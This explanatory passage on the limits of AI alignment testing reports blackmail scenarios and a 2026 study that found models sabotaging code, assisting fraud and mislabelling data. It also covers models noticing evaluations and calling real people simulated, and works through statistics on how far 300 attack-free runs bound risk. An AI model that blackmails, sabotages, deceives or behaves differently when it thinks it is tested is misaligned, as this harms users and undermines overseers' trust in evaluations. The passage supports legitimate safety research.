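Overrating a model's alignment may also do more harm than overrating earlier AI systems. Researchers who overrate an image classifier may waste years refining the wrong design. Watson for Oncology could recommend a poor treatment, but a doctor still had to accept it. A company that overrates an agent's alignment may let it work for hours on real computers with nobody checking each step.

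Imperfect tests have still found real faults. The blackmail scenarios were artificial, but they led Anthropic to discover that nearly all its safety training had used conversations where the model had no tools. The company then changed the training. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) used similar dilemmas and found recent models sabotaging code, assisting fraud and mislabelling data.

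Developers might dismiss such results because the model identified the situation as not real. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend counting the misbehaviour as evidence anyway. Mythos 5 had also labelled a real person as simulated, often for reasons that did not support the conclusion. For example, it treated a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant as a sign that the maintainer was simulated, although many human programmers use such assistants.

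Passing a safety test is limited evidence of safety even when the model does not detect that it is being tested. Opus 5.5 made no attacks in 300 runs of AISI's exercises. A model that attacked in 1 percent of such runs would still have about a 5 percent chance of making no attacks in 300 independent runs (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). The result can therefore rule out rates much above 1 percent, but a 1 percent rate would still produce about 1,000 attacks in 100,000 similar tasks. The runs were also not fully independent, because AISI used each of its 100 scenarios three times. More runs of the same scenarios would not show how the model behaves in a different kind of task.
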